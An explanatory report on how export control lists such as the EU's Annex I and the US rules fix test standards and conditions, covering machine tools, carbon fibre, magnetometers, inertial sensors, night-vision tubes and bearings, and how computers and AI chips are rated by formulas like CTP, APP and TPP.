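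In the United States, federal agencies can incorporate into their regulations only the edition of a standard that the Office of the Federal Register has approved. The Office's rules exclude later revisions, so an agency that wants a newer edition has to amend its regulation.

When a standard changes, someone has to amend the control list before it refers to the new edition. Wassenaar changes its lists by consensus at a yearly meeting, so any one member (there were 41 in 2015) can block an update that all the others want. Meanwhile, testers switch to the new edition and use software with its formulas built in. Exporters then have to recalculate their results by the old method or ask an official to accept the new one, as the EU's footnote invited them to do.

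A dated reference can also leave smaller questions open, such as whether later amendments apply. A retailer's page for ISO's fourth edition lists a British version that includes a 2016 amendment. By ISO's convention, only undated references include amendments, so this one probably doesn't affect 2B001, but the entry's wording leaves this uncertain.

Drafters can keep a control list current by citing the new edition of a standard. For coordinate measuring machines, the EU's list cited the 2001 edition of ISO 10360-2 in 2007 and the 2009 edition by 2014, with the same limit. But the same limit can cover different machines when the test changes, so drafters need to compare results from both editions before they update the citation.

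Lawmakers could also have specified the number of standard deviations in the entry. Most of the 1997 revision hardly affected who needed a licence, but the change from three standard deviations to two did. A phrase such as "using three standard deviations" would have prevented that effect while letting testers use the current procedure for everything else. However, it is hard to know in advance which choices will matter. ISO 230-2 had four editions in 26 years, and a test of AI capability would probably need new ones much more often.

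### When is a national standard equivalent?

Until June 2013, the US entry for machine tools cited only ISO standards. The Bureau then added "or national equivalents" to match the Wassenaar text. The phrase causes no trouble where a country has adopted the ISO text word for word. The retailer's page lists the British and Spanish versions of the fourth edition as identical to the original, but the Spanish one is dated 2016, so an exporter who looks only at the date could mistake it for a different edition.

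Older national standards sometimes used the same words for other quantities. When the committee added its two measures of constant error in 1997, ISO explained that one corresponded to "accuracy" in the American standard ANSI B5.54 and the other to "positional deviation" in VDI 3441, a guideline of the Association of German Engineers. Neither includes scatter. The American measure is the span of the mean deviations in both directions. The German one is the span after the tester averages the two directions at each target, which removes most of the slack between them.

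Here are all four results for the same lathe axis:

| Standard | Name of the figure | Result (μm) | Licence at a limit of 6? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 230-2:1988 | Accuracy | 6.6 | No |
| ISO 230-2:1997 | Accuracy | 5.4 | Yes |
| ANSI B5.54 | Accuracy | 3.0 | Yes |
| VDI 3441 | Positional deviation | 2.0 | Yes |

An exporter has no reason to choose the American or German figure, because both make it more likely that the machine needs a licence. But a customs officer who reads "accuracy 4 μm" in an old brochure for a used American machine may stop a shipment that is legal because the ISO figure would be 8 μm. The lists don't specify whether ANSI B5.54 counts as equivalent to the ISO standard. A sensible test would be whether the two give the same number for the same machine, and they don't.

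The EU's 2007 control list covered machines that finish large gears to "AGMA 14 or better", using the American Gear Manufacturers Association's scale, and gave ISO 1328 class 3 as the equivalent. On the older AGMA scale, a higher number meant a more precise gear, while on the ISO scale a lower number did. AGMA reversed its numbering in the early 2000s to match the direction of ISO's. The EU entry did not specify which year's AGMA standard applied, and its wording was the same in 2014. The threshold made no sense under the newest AGMA standard, but the ISO class in brackets made the intended precision clear.

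### Must the public be able to read the standard for free?

Annex I is free to read, but ISO 230-2:2014 is sold, and ISO forbids posting it online without written permission. An exporter can therefore face penalties under a rule whose details they must pay to read. Courts in the EU and the United States have ruled on standards that laws rely on but that are not free to read.

The closest EU case concerned cigarettes. An EU directive caps the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide that a cigarette may emit and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods. A Dutch anti-smoking foundation argued that these methods understate what smokers inhale, because smokers' fingers and lips cover small ventilation holes in the filter that the laboratory machine leaves open. It also objected that the EU had not published the standards in its Official Journal. In February 2022, in *Stichting Rookpreventie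 Jeugd*, the Court of Justice of the EU upheld the directive's use of the ISO methods. But it held that standards not published there bind only companies that can obtain the official text through a standards body, not the general public.

By that reasoning, ISO 230-2 almost certainly binds a machine-tool manufacturer. Someone who sells a single used lathe from a closed workshop might have a better argument that the standard does not bind them, though anyone in business can buy it.

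In March 2024 the same court went further for harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that meets one is presumed to satisfy the matching EU law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that posts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know had asked the Commission for four such standards, on toys and nickel, and the Commission had refused. The court annulled the refusal because these standards are part of EU law and people have an overriding interest in reading them. ISO and its sister organisation for electrical standards, the IEC, sued the Commission in late 2024 over the release of standards based on theirs.

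The 2024 ruling doesn't cover ISO 230-2, because a mention in Annex I doesn't make it a harmonised standard. The court's reasoning still seems to apply more strongly to ISO 230-2 than to toy standards, because a toy maker can usually prove safety in another way, whereas an exporter has to use the test in the list or a national equivalent. But the case was decided on the right to see documents that EU institutions hold, so an applicant would first have to show that the Commission had a copy.

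American law approaches the question mainly through copyright. Federal agencies can incorporate a standard into law without printing it if it is reasonably available to the people it affects, and a standard that costs money can qualify. Three standards organisations sued Public.Resource.Org, which had posted hundreds of incorporated standards. In September 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use, an exception to copyright. The court didn't decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. It also didn't order anyone to publish standards, so free access still depends on volunteers willing to buy them, post them and defend themselves in court.

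## How are test conditions fixed for sensors, navigation instruments and materials?

ISO 230-2 contains most of what someone needs to test a machine tool. Few entries in the other categories of the European Commission's Annex I have a comparable procedure. Some cite a test method and add their own conditions. Others state one condition, such as a frequency, or rely on the manufacturer's product specification.

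### Carbon fibre and resin

Entry 1C010 covers carbon fibre, which is used in rocket motor cases and centrifuge rotors as well as aircraft and bicycles. A fibre needs a licence if it exceeds limits on both stiffness and strength for its weight. Stiffness is measured by the tensile modulus, the pull per unit of cross-section that stretches the fibre by a given proportion. Tensile strength is the pull per unit of cross-section that breaks it. The annex divides each by the weight of a cubic metre of the fibre, which gives a result in metres. For strength, the result is the length of fibre that could hang from one end before it snapped under its own weight. The limits are 14.65 million metres for stiffness and 268,200 metres for strength.

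Suppose a hypothetical fibre has a density of 1,800 kilograms per cubic metre, a modulus of 260 gigapascals and a strength of 4,900 megapascals. A cubic metre of it weighs 17,658 newtons. Dividing the modulus and the strength by that weight gives a specific modulus of 14.72 million metres and a specific tensile strength of 277,500 metres, so the fibre needs a licence. If the modulus were 258 gigapascals, less than 1 per cent lower, the specific modulus would be 14.61 million metres and the fibre wouldn't need one.

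With a margin that small, the test conditions matter, and the drafters specified many of them. The definitions at the front of the annex set the temperature at 23 ± 2 °C and the relative humidity at 50 ± 5 per cent. A technical note requires Method A of ISO 10618:2004, in which the tester soaks a bundle of filaments in resin and hardens the resin before pulling the bundle. In a dry bundle, the filaments would share the load unevenly and break one after another, which would lower the measured strength. A drop of 4 per cent would take the invented fibre below the strength limit. Method A probably also settles how to calculate the modulus. Carbon fibre gets slightly stiffer as it stretches, so the result depends on which part of the stretch the tester uses.

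Fabrics and mats are weaker than the fibres in them, so another note requires exporters to use the properties of the fibres before weaving. Weaving a controlled fibre therefore doesn't remove it from control.

Resins raise a similar problem because their properties depend on how they are treated. Entry 1C008 covers certain heat-resistant plastics by their glass transition temperature, the point at which a hard plastic softens and becomes rubbery. For aromatic polyimides the threshold is 232 °C. Damp or partly cured (hardened) resin softens at a lower temperature, so a note to the entry requires a dry specimen that is at least 90 per cent cured, using the curing process that gives the highest glass transition temperature. The note also specifies a bending test from ASTM, an American standards body.

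For fibre that already has resin in it, 1C010 uses the same bending test and the same minimum cure of 90 per cent, but doesn't require the curing process that gives the highest result. Suppose a resin softens at 226 °C after a standard cure that takes it to 92 per cent, and at 240 °C after further heating. Under 1C008, only the higher figure counts. Under 1C010, either test seems to comply, so if the limit for that type of resin is 232 °C, the exporter can avoid a licence by using the lower figure.

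Some powders have a looser rule. Entry 1C111 covers zirconium, beryllium and magnesium powder for rocket propellant if at least 90 per cent of the particles are smaller than 60 micrometres. It suggests techniques "such as using a sieve, laser diffraction or optical scanning", which can give different results when the particles aren't round. A needle 50 micrometres wide and 100 long can pass through a 60-micrometre sieve end first. Laser diffraction gives the size of an equivalent sphere, and a sphere with the needle's volume is about 72 micrometres across. For spherical aluminium powder, the same entry requires a specific sieving standard, ISO 2591-1:1988.

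The wording of some conditions could mislead a specialist. For nickel alloys, 1C002 sets a threshold for the number of load cycles a sample survives at a "stress ratio" of 1. Engineers often define the stress ratio as the lowest stress divided by the highest, so a ratio of 1 would mean a constant load with no cycles. The note to 1C002 instead defines it as the highest stress minus the lowest, divided by the highest, so a ratio of 1 means the load drops to zero in each cycle.

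### Magnetometers and the missing frequency

Magnetometers measure magnetic fields, and sensitive ones can help an aircraft find a submarine by the small disturbance its steel hull makes. Entry 6A006 sets limits on their sensitivity, which it defines as the noise floor of the device itself, the weakest signal it can pick out. For fluxgate magnetometers, a common type with a magnetic core, the limit is 10 picotesla per square root hertz at a frequency of 1 hertz. (A picotesla is a trillionth of a tesla, and the Earth's field is around 50 million picotesla.)

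The unit contains a square root because of how noise adds up. A sensor's noise is spread over many frequencies, so an instrument that measures a wider band collects more of it. If the noise is equally strong at every frequency, the total grows with the square root of the bandwidth. A sensor with a noise level of 10 picotesla per square root hertz has 10 picotesla of noise in a band 1 hertz wide and 100 picotesla in a band 100 hertz wide. Averaging for four times as long narrows the band to a quarter, which halves the noise. Dividing the noise by the square root of the bandwidth gives a figure that doesn't depend on the bandwidth or the averaging time.

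But most sensors are noisier at low frequencies. A common approximation is

S(f) = S₀ × √(1 + f_c / f)

where S₀ is the noise at high frequencies and f_c is the corner frequency, below which the extra low-frequency noise dominates. The table applies the formula to two invented magnetometers, both with a corner frequency of 5 hertz. The fluxgate has an S₀ of 6 picotesla and the fibre-optic one an S₀ of 600.

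| Frequency (Hz) | Fluxgate (pT/√Hz) | Fibre-optic (pT/√Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 | 4,285 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 1,470 |
| 3 | 9.8 | 980 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 735 |
| 100 | 6.1 | 615 |
| Limit in 6A006 | 10 at 1 Hz | 1,000, no frequency given |

The fluxgate doesn't need a licence because its noise is above the limit at 1 hertz, the frequency specified in the entry. A brochure that gave its noise at 100 hertz would suggest that it did need one.

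For the fibre-optic instrument, the entry sets a limit of 1 nanotesla (1,000 picotesla) per square root hertz but doesn't specify a frequency. The instrument's noise falls below that limit at frequencies above about 2.8 hertz. An exporter who tests at 1 hertz can conclude that the instrument is not controlled, while a licensing officer who reads the maker's figure for 10 hertz can conclude that it is. The exporter probably has the better case, since 1 hertz is the reference for most of the other types in the entry and low-frequency signals matter most for finding submarines. The drafters could have prevented the dispute by stating a frequency.

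Induction coils become more sensitive as the frequency rises, so they have a separate limit for each of three frequency bands. The limits, in picotesla per square root hertz, are 50 below 1 hertz, 1 from 1 to 10 hertz and 0.1 above 10 hertz.

### Gyroscopes and accelerometers

An inertial navigation system works out its position without outside signals. Accelerometers measure its acceleration, gyroscopes measure its rotation, and a computer adds up the readings. The computer also adds up any bias, which is the small false reading an instrument gives when there is nothing to measure. *Fine-structure Raman interferometry with metastable barium for magnetically resilient inertial sensing* (2026) explains that a constant accelerometer bias acts like a real force in the calculation. A gyroscope bias tilts the computed horizontal, so the computer counts part of gravity as sideways acceleration.

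A constant accelerometer bias of 130 micro-g, or 130 millionths of the Earth's gravity, produces a position error that swings between zero and about 1.7 kilometres. A gyroscope bias of half a degree per hour is far worse, and adds some 55 kilometres of error for every hour of travel. Annex I uses both figures as limits:

| Instrument, as its maker specifies it | Property | Limit | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
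| Accelerometer for up to 15 g | Bias stability | 130 micro-g | One year |
| Accelerometer for more than 15 g and up to 100 g | Bias repeatability | 1,250 micro-g | One year |
| Gyroscope with a range under 500 degrees per second | Bias stability | 0.5 degrees per hour | One month |
| Gyroscope with a range of 500 degrees per second or more | Bias stability | 4 degrees per hour | Three minutes |

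(Other properties, such as scale factor, the ratio of output to input, have limits of their own. In the second row an accelerometer must be within both limits to need a licence.)

The annex cites IEEE 528-2001 for its terms. This standard defines words such as "bias" but doesn't describe how to run the test. Bias is the average output "over a specified time" and "at specified operating conditions", and each entry has to supply both. Stability is the standard deviation of the changes from the calibrated value while the temperature is stable. Repeatability covers changes that appear when conditions vary or the instrument is switched off between measurements. The entries supply the period, a fixed calibration value and, for gyroscopes, a 1 g environment, which in practice means a bench on the ground. They don't specify which stable temperature to use or how to mount a gyroscope relative to gravity,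 although some types drift differently when turned on their side.

A product's data sheet usually has a different figure, also called bias stability or bias instability. Engineers get it from the Allan deviation, a measure of how much an instrument's average reading changes from one stretch of time to the next. The developers of a chip-scale gyroscope describe the procedure in *Noise-resilient nanophotonic gyroscope with sub-prad phase resolution* (2026). They recorded the output for two hours with the gyroscope at rest, 72 million samples in all, and subtracted the overall mean. They then cut the record into intervals of length τ, averaged each one and compared neighbours:

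σ(τ) = √[ Σ(Ω̄ᵢ₊₁ − Ω̄ᵢ)² / (2(M − 1)) ]

Ω̄ᵢ is the average over interval i, and M is the number of intervals. For short intervals, random noise makes σ large. Longer intervals average out the noise, so σ falls until slow drift raises it again. The developers reported the lowest point on the curve as the bias instability.

The Allan deviation has little to do with what the control list limits. Its formula compares only neighbouring intervals, so a constant bias has no effect on it, as *Using Inertial Sensors for Position and Orientation Estimation* (2017) points out. An accelerometer whose bias had shifted by 1,000 micro-g since calibration could still have an excellent Allan deviation.

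A low bias instability doesn't prove that an accelerometer meets the annex's limit of 130 micro-g, which applies to drift from the calibrated value over a year. *Towards Navigation-Grade and Deployable Optomechanical Accelerometry* (2025) reports tests of an accelerometer at room temperature in a sound-isolating enclosure. Its Allan deviation was lowest for 579-second averages, and the paper gives a bias instability of 20.3 micro-g. The bias also ramped steadily by 72 micro-g per hour, which would move it 130 micro-g from its calibrated value in about 1.8 hours if the ramp continued. Without the ramp, the measured random wandering of 0.79 micro-g per square root second would typically move it that far in 7.5 hours. The ramp may come from a warming room and stop, so this calculation doesn't prove that the accelerometer is outside the limit.

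Data sheets that give both kinds of figure confirm the gap. *Customizable Stochastic High Fidelity Model of the Sensors and Camera* (2021) lists the figures for the sensors of a small unmanned aircraft, mostly from the makers' data sheets:

| Sensor | Stability during one run | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer | 70 micro-g | ±16,000 micro-g |
| Gyroscope | 5.1 degrees per hour | ±720 degrees per hour |

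The accelerometer's first figure is below both limits in Annex I, and its second is far above both. An exporter who entered 70 on a classification form would apply for a licence that the bias limits don't require.

For gyroscopes, the maker's specification also decides which test applies. Suppose a gyroscope's bias varies by 1 degree per hour over three minutes and by 2 over a month. If its specified range is 450 degrees per second, the one-month limit of 0.5 applies, and its bias varies too much for it to be controlled. If the range is 500, the three-minute limit of 4 applies, and the gyroscope needs a licence because its bias varies by less than that. The two versions could have the same mechanism and differ only in the electronics or software that sets the range.

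Even for navigation, specialists don't agree that the lowest Allan deviation is the right measure. *Analytic Method for Estimating Aircraft Fix Displacement from Gyroscope's Allan-Deviation Parameters* (2022) concludes that it isn't enough to predict an aircraft's position error, and recommends a figure that reflects long-term drift, such as the highest Allan deviation, which is closer to the annex's periods of a month and a year. It also finds that a gyroscope with very little noise can drift more and still be good enough for inertial navigation, so a limit on noise or drift alone will misjudge some instruments.

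A long measurement period is hard to test in full, because few makers will hold a new accelerometer for a year before selling it. They presumably rely on shorter tests, older units of the same model or a forecast. The annex doesn't specify how to extrapolate.

### Which lamp for an image intensifier?

Image intensifier tubes are the core of many night-vision goggles. Light strikes a thin layer called a photocathode, which releases electrons, and the tube multiplies them to make a brighter picture. Entry 6A002 combines several properties of the tube, including the spacing of the holes in the plate that multiplies the electrons. This spacing must be 12 micrometres or less, and because it is a geometric property, it can be measured with a microscope.

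Some tubes multiply the electrons in a pixelated sensor instead, and for these the limit is a spacing of 500 micrometres or less between "non-binned" pixels. Binning combines neighbouring pixels into one, so without that word a maker could turn a spacing of 250 micrometres into 750 by grouping pixels in threes.

The photocathode is harder to measure because the result depends on the lamp used. Controls apply to multialkali photocathodes whose luminous sensitivity, the current they produce per lumen of light, exceeds 350 microamperes per lumen. Lumens measure how bright light looks to the human eye, so they exclude infrared light. But many of these photocathodes respond to near-infrared light, so they produce more current per lumen under a lamp that emits more of it.

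The entry doesn't name a lamp, but the industry conventionally uses a tungsten lamp at 2,856 kelvin. For an ideal glowing body at that temperature, the light at 800 nanometres, in the near infrared, is about 2.5 times as strong as the light at 560 nanometres, close to where the eye is most sensitive. At 2,700 kelvin the ratio is about 2.9. A tube that scores 340 with the usual lamp needs only a 3 per cent rise to pass the limit, and a slightly cooler lamp could produce that rise. The convention seems to be followed widely enough that the omission rarely matters, but a licensing officer who had to defend the choice of lamp in court could not cite the entry.

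The limit for photocathodes made of other semiconductors avoids the problem because it uses radiant sensitivity, the current per watt at a given wavelength, and takes the maximum over all wavelengths. Gallium arsenide photocathodes have no sensitivity limit, so nobody has to measure their sensitivity.

### Bearings: the maker's word

Entry 2A001 covers ball and roller bearings with rings and rolling elements made of monel (a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy) or beryllium. It controls them when all their tolerances are "specified by the manufacturer" as ISO 492 Class 4, Class 2 or better. A tolerance is the error allowed in a dimension, and a lower ISO 492 class number means a tighter tolerance. Among other properties, the classes limit radial runout, the amount by which a ring wobbles as it turns. For a bearing with a 25-millimetre bore, the inner ring may wobble by about 4 micrometres in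 Class 5, 3 in Class 4 and 2.5 in Class 2.

Exporters can look up the class in the maker's catalogue instead of measuring the bearings themselves, because the maker is responsible for testing that the bearings meet it. The control list can therefore leave out much of the detail about testing. A monel ring with a 25-millimetre bore grows by about a third of a micrometre per degree of warming, so a ring seven degrees warmer than the gauge would use up the whole 2.5 micrometres that Class 2 allows for its bore. The maker has to account for this temperature difference to keep its customers, whatever the control list requires.

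But the maker also decides which tolerance class to specify. It can sell a batch of bearings that would all pass Class 4 as Class 5, and as the entry is worded, the batch needs no licence. The word "all" creates another gap. Some makers sell spindle bearings that run as smoothly as Class 2 but have Class 4 dimensional tolerances. A related entry, 2A101, requires Class 2 throughout for certain small radial bearings, so it doesn't cover bearings of this mixed type, although a missile builder probably wants smooth running.

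The annex takes the opposite approach with "space-qualified" parts, which include some light detectors in Category 6. An item can qualify by being designed, made or successfully tested for use above 100 kilometres. A successful test qualifies only the item tested, not others from the same production run.

### What the drafters left open

| Entry | Standard cited | Conditions written into the list | Left to the maker | Left open |
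|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon fibre (1C010) | ISO 10618:2004, Method A | Temperature, humidity, fibre before weaving | – | Very little |
| Resin in fibre (1C010) | ASTM D 7028-07 and E 2160-04 | Dry, at least 90 per cent cured if it hardens by curing | – | Curing process |
| Magnetometers (6A006) | None | 1 Hz for most types | – | Frequency for fibre-optic types |
| Gyroscopes and accelerometers (Category 7) | IEEE 528-2001, for terms only | Period, fixed calibration, 1 g for gyroscopes | Range of acceleration and rotation | Temperature, test procedure |
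| Image intensifiers (6A002) | None | Unbinned pixels | – | Lamp |
| Bearings (2A001) | ISO 492, no year | Material | Tolerance class | Edition |

Unspecified test conditions have had their clearest effect on inertial sensors. Makers test by their own conventions, so buyers get a figure that has the same name as the legal one but may have been measured differently. The compilation of drone sensor figures corrected those that looked suspicious, but a customs officer can't do that with a data sheet. Someone who needs a classification has to ask the maker, who knows the product best but has an interest in the answer.

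Unspecified test conditions elsewhere have probably caused less trouble, because one convention dominates, as with the lamp, or because few products come near the limit. Test methods cited by date can become outdated. The annex still cites the 2001 edition of IEEE's terminology standard, although IEEE issued a new one in 2019.

### Changes in the 2024 and 2025 lists

The Wassenaar list of December 2024, which took effect in the EU in November 2025, left most of these conditions unchanged. *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* lists only editorial changes for image sensors, cameras and inertial systems, and doesn't mention the entries for magnetometers and ISO 492 bearings. Laser diodes got new output-power limits and two new sub-entries, but the summary shows no change in how power is measured.

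A few changes concern measurement directly. For real-time oscilloscopes, the list now defines the "upper 3 dB frequency". The term ordinarily means the highest frequency the instrument can show before the signal's power drops by half. Without a definition, a maker could use a different cut-off and advertise a different bandwidth. For lasers, the drafters moved the definition of wall-plug efficiency, the share of electrical power that comes out as light, to the front of the annex. This definition counts the power used for cooling as well as for the laser itself. If a laser emits 1,000 watts, draws 4,000 watts and needs another 2,000 watts for its power supply and cooler, its efficiency is 16.7 per cent under the annex's definition and 25 per cent without the extras. Some laser entries have a limit of 18 per cent, so the choice of definition can decide whether a laser needs a licence.

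The next list came out on 5 December 2025, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025). The EU's November 2026 update aligns Annex I with decisions that Wassenaar and two other regimes took in 2025, as The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported when the Commission announced it. None of the main additions that AEB lists is a laser, a camera or a navigation instrument.

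Each condition also has to be correct in every official EU language, because all the versions have equal legal force. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation correcting certain language versions of Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2026), adopted that June, corrects errors in the Dutch, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Lithuanian, Slovak, Slovenian and Swedish texts. The November 2025 annex had introduced some of these errors, and exporters had been applying it for more than seven months when the correction came.

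## How are computers and chips rated without running a program?

Control lists rate a computer by its theoretical peak speed, which an exporter calculates from the machine's design rather than by timing it on a benchmark, a standard program that everyone runs. A processor that can finish four additions or multiplications in each tick of its clock, at 3 billion ticks a second, has a peak of 12 billion operations a second, even if no real program ever reaches that speed.

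The main advantage of a calculated rating is that software can't lower it. An exporter close to the limit wants a slow result and could get one on any benchmark by using badly tuned software, which the buyer could replace the next day. An official can also check the rating from the maker's data sheet, without access to the machine.

A benchmark also needs a workload that everyone accepts. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes how an advisory committee considered Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. The committee noted that the score depends on the operating system, so exporters couldn't be sure of a computer's score if they didn't know which system the customer would install. Industry representatives said that firms would never agree on which benchmarks to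 use, and that designers could get around any that officials picked.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

In 1991 the US Commerce Department adopted Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), which it expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) sets out the calculation in three steps:

1. For each computing element, usually an arithmetic unit, the exporter finds the highest rate at which it can calculate.
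2. The exporter multiplies that rate by 1/3 + WL/96, where WL is the word length, the number of bits in each number. The factor is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit ones. If the element handles several word lengths, the highest result counts.
3. The exporter adds up the elements, starting with the fastest and discounting the rest. Those that share memory count at 75 per cent. Those that don't count at 75 per cent up to the 32nd element, and the share falls in stages to 30 per cent beyond the 256th. Slow connections reduce it further.

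Suppose an element can do 1,000 million additions a second on 64-bit numbers or 2,000 million on 32-bit ones. These speeds convert to 1,000 and 1,333 MTOPS. Its rating is the higher figure, 1,333, although a scientist who needs 64-bit precision would get only 1,000.

The third step has larger effects. If a maker builds a hundred processors, each rated at 1,000 MTOPS and not sharing memory, into one machine with fast data channels, the formula gives 59,650 MTOPS. With channels at half the speed needed for full credit, it gives 34,450. But under the rules, exporters were not to add up the ratings of computers joined by an ordinary local area network, so a hundred separate machines stayed at 1,000 each. The basic limit in 2001 was 6,500 MTOPS, although exceptions allowed much faster machines to go to many countries without a licence.

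### The case against MTOPS

Gordon Bell, a computer designer, criticized CTP while it was still a proposal. His article *If You Like Pointless Exercises* argued that no machine could ever reach its CTP, because the figure mixed logical, integer and floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point, suited to scientific work) with some arbitrary constants. Bell preferred the existing measure, the processor data rate, because it nearly matched makers' advertised speeds and experiments could verify it. He also suggested setting limits with one or two benchmarks, such as Linpack, chosen according to what the government wanted to stop.

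Academic reviewers were less critical of CTP at first. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) used it to look for a workable limit in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study for the Commerce and Defense departments. They estimated that officials could not control machines below 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, because too many were on sale through too many channels. A group of militarily important research programs needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, so a limit could be set in between. But the researchers warned that CTP ignored how fast computers communicate with one another, which matters for military command systems. They also urged the government to review the limit at least once a year.

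In December 1997 a meeting of officials, industry representatives and academics compared MTOPS ratings with the performance of delivered systems. They found differences of up to a factor of two, but still considered MTOPS good enough for a single computing element. By 2000, however, experts consulted by GAO called the measure "outdated and invalid". It did not account for how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory, or for clusters, which are groups of ordinary computers that work together. Researchers had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from openly sold parts, when the licensing limit for countries such as China and Russia was 28,000.

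The Commerce and Defense departments broadly accepted these criticisms but rejected GAO's call for an expert panel, saying they were already studying the matter. GAO asked for evidence of such a study and received none. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report to Congress, notes that supporters of MTOPS argued that it gave everyone a common scale and that an imperfect benchmark was better than none. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, disagreed, arguing that no single number, including MTOPS, could measure a system adequately.

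The clustering problem was more serious than the factor-of-two error. Officials raised the limits so often that an error of that size amounted to a year or two of progress. In 2002, for example, they more than doubled the limit for China's group of countries, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. But a better formula for single machines would not have stopped anyone from buying many small ones. GAO acknowledged that none of the three replacements the advisory committee had examined would prevent this.

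### Adjusted Peak Performance

The Wassenaar states agreed to replace CTP with a new formula in December 2005, and the United States adopted it the following April. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP overstated the scientific power of cheap microprocessors by as much as a factor of two because it counted short-word operations. It also did not distinguish systems built from these chips from vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers at once and mattered more for national security.

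Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) counts only additions and multiplications on floating-point numbers of 64 bits or more:

APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is each processor's peak rate, and the weight W is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The result is measured in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The first limit was 0.75 WT.

A maker could put 208 of the processors from the start of this section, which peak at 12 billion operations a second, in one computer without needing a licence. For vector processors of the same speed, the limit would be 69.

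The Bureau chose the weights by comparing vector and other machines on Linpack and a range of applications, and called 0.3 a "rough approximation" of the difference. APP therefore relies on an old benchmark result that isn't updated as machines change. It also counts a processor as a vector processor only if it has at least eight vector registers (small, fast stores) that hold at least 64 numbers each. An otherwise identical design with registers half that length gets a third of the rating.

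The Bureau had also considered counting memory or connection speed, but decided that such formulas raised problems of definition or required more of the makers' confidential data. It still didn't add together the performance of computers on a local area network, so clusters remained outside the control.

The formula made compliance easier. Intel publishes APP values for its processors, so customers can look them up. Under the US rules, if a maker claims in a manual or brochure that processors can work simultaneously, the exporter has to count them all.

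But changing the unit did not justify setting the limit at 0.75 WT. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the justification for that limit did not fully comply with a 1998 law, which requires the President to explain to Congress what a new limit means for national security. Faster computers soon made the limit outdated, and by 2021 the EU's list had a limit of 29 WT.

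### Total Processing Performance

APP also leaves out most of the work AI chips do. Training a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, takes a huge number of multiplications but little precision, so the chips mostly use numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which APP doesn't count. A processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers has an APP of zero. Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of 2020, has a published 64-bit peak of 9.7 trillion operations a second. At a weight of 0.3, that is 2.9 WT, a tenth of the EU's 2021 limit.

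In October 2022 the United States therefore created a new entry, 3A090, which gave credit for short words again. A year later the Bureau rewrote it, in part to "simplify the calculations required", as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains. The rewritten entry uses Total Processing Performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can do per second. Each of these operations multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Data sheets usually count that as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2, so an exporter can normally just multiply the advertised rate by the bit length. If the chip handles several bit lengths, the highest result counts.

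Nvidia's published peaks for the A100 give these results:

| Number format | Trillion operations a second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit floating point | 9.7 | 621 |
| 16-bit floating point | 312 | 4,992 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 624 | 4,992 |

The limit is 4,800, so the A100 is 4 per cent over it. Nvidia also advertises 624 trillion 16-bit operations a second for data with many zeros, which the chip can skip. Using that rate would double the TPP to 9,984, but under the entry, exporters must use the rate for dense data, without skipping.

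The 16-bit and 8-bit rows agree because halving the word length doubles the A100's speed, and TPP gives half the credit. Under CTP, shorter words lost value much more slowly. The table shows how much one floating-point operation counts under each formula, compared with a 64-bit one:

| Word length | CTP | APP | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 32 bits | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 16 bits | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

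At least one 2022 entry did not adjust for word length. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists a companion entry for less powerful chips, 3A991.p, which sets a limit of 8 TOPS (trillion operations a second) without specifying a bit length. Read literally, it counts an operation on 4-bit numbers the same as one on 64-bit numbers.

A limit on TPP alone would let a buyer replace one controlled chip with several smaller ones. The 2023 entry therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. (Only circuits with modern, non-planar transistors count towards the area.) The A100 covers 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 6.04. A chip with half the area and half the computing units would have a TPP of 2,496 but the same density, and it would still need a licence under the second row of this table:

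| Part of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

Chips rated below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, so classification can depend on marketing as well as calculated performance. The 2022 version had no density test. It covered only chips that met a minimum speed for transferring data to other chips, so makers could stay outside the entry by slowing the connections.

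Even a simple formula can only be applied if its input is published. *A Growing Yard*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that makers of central processing units, the general-purpose chips in every computer, often don't report TOPS. It asks the Bureau to explain how to calculate TOPS for these chips. The unit is now routine for AI chips, and US licence applicants have to state the total TPP of each item, according to the regulation text on CustomsMobile.

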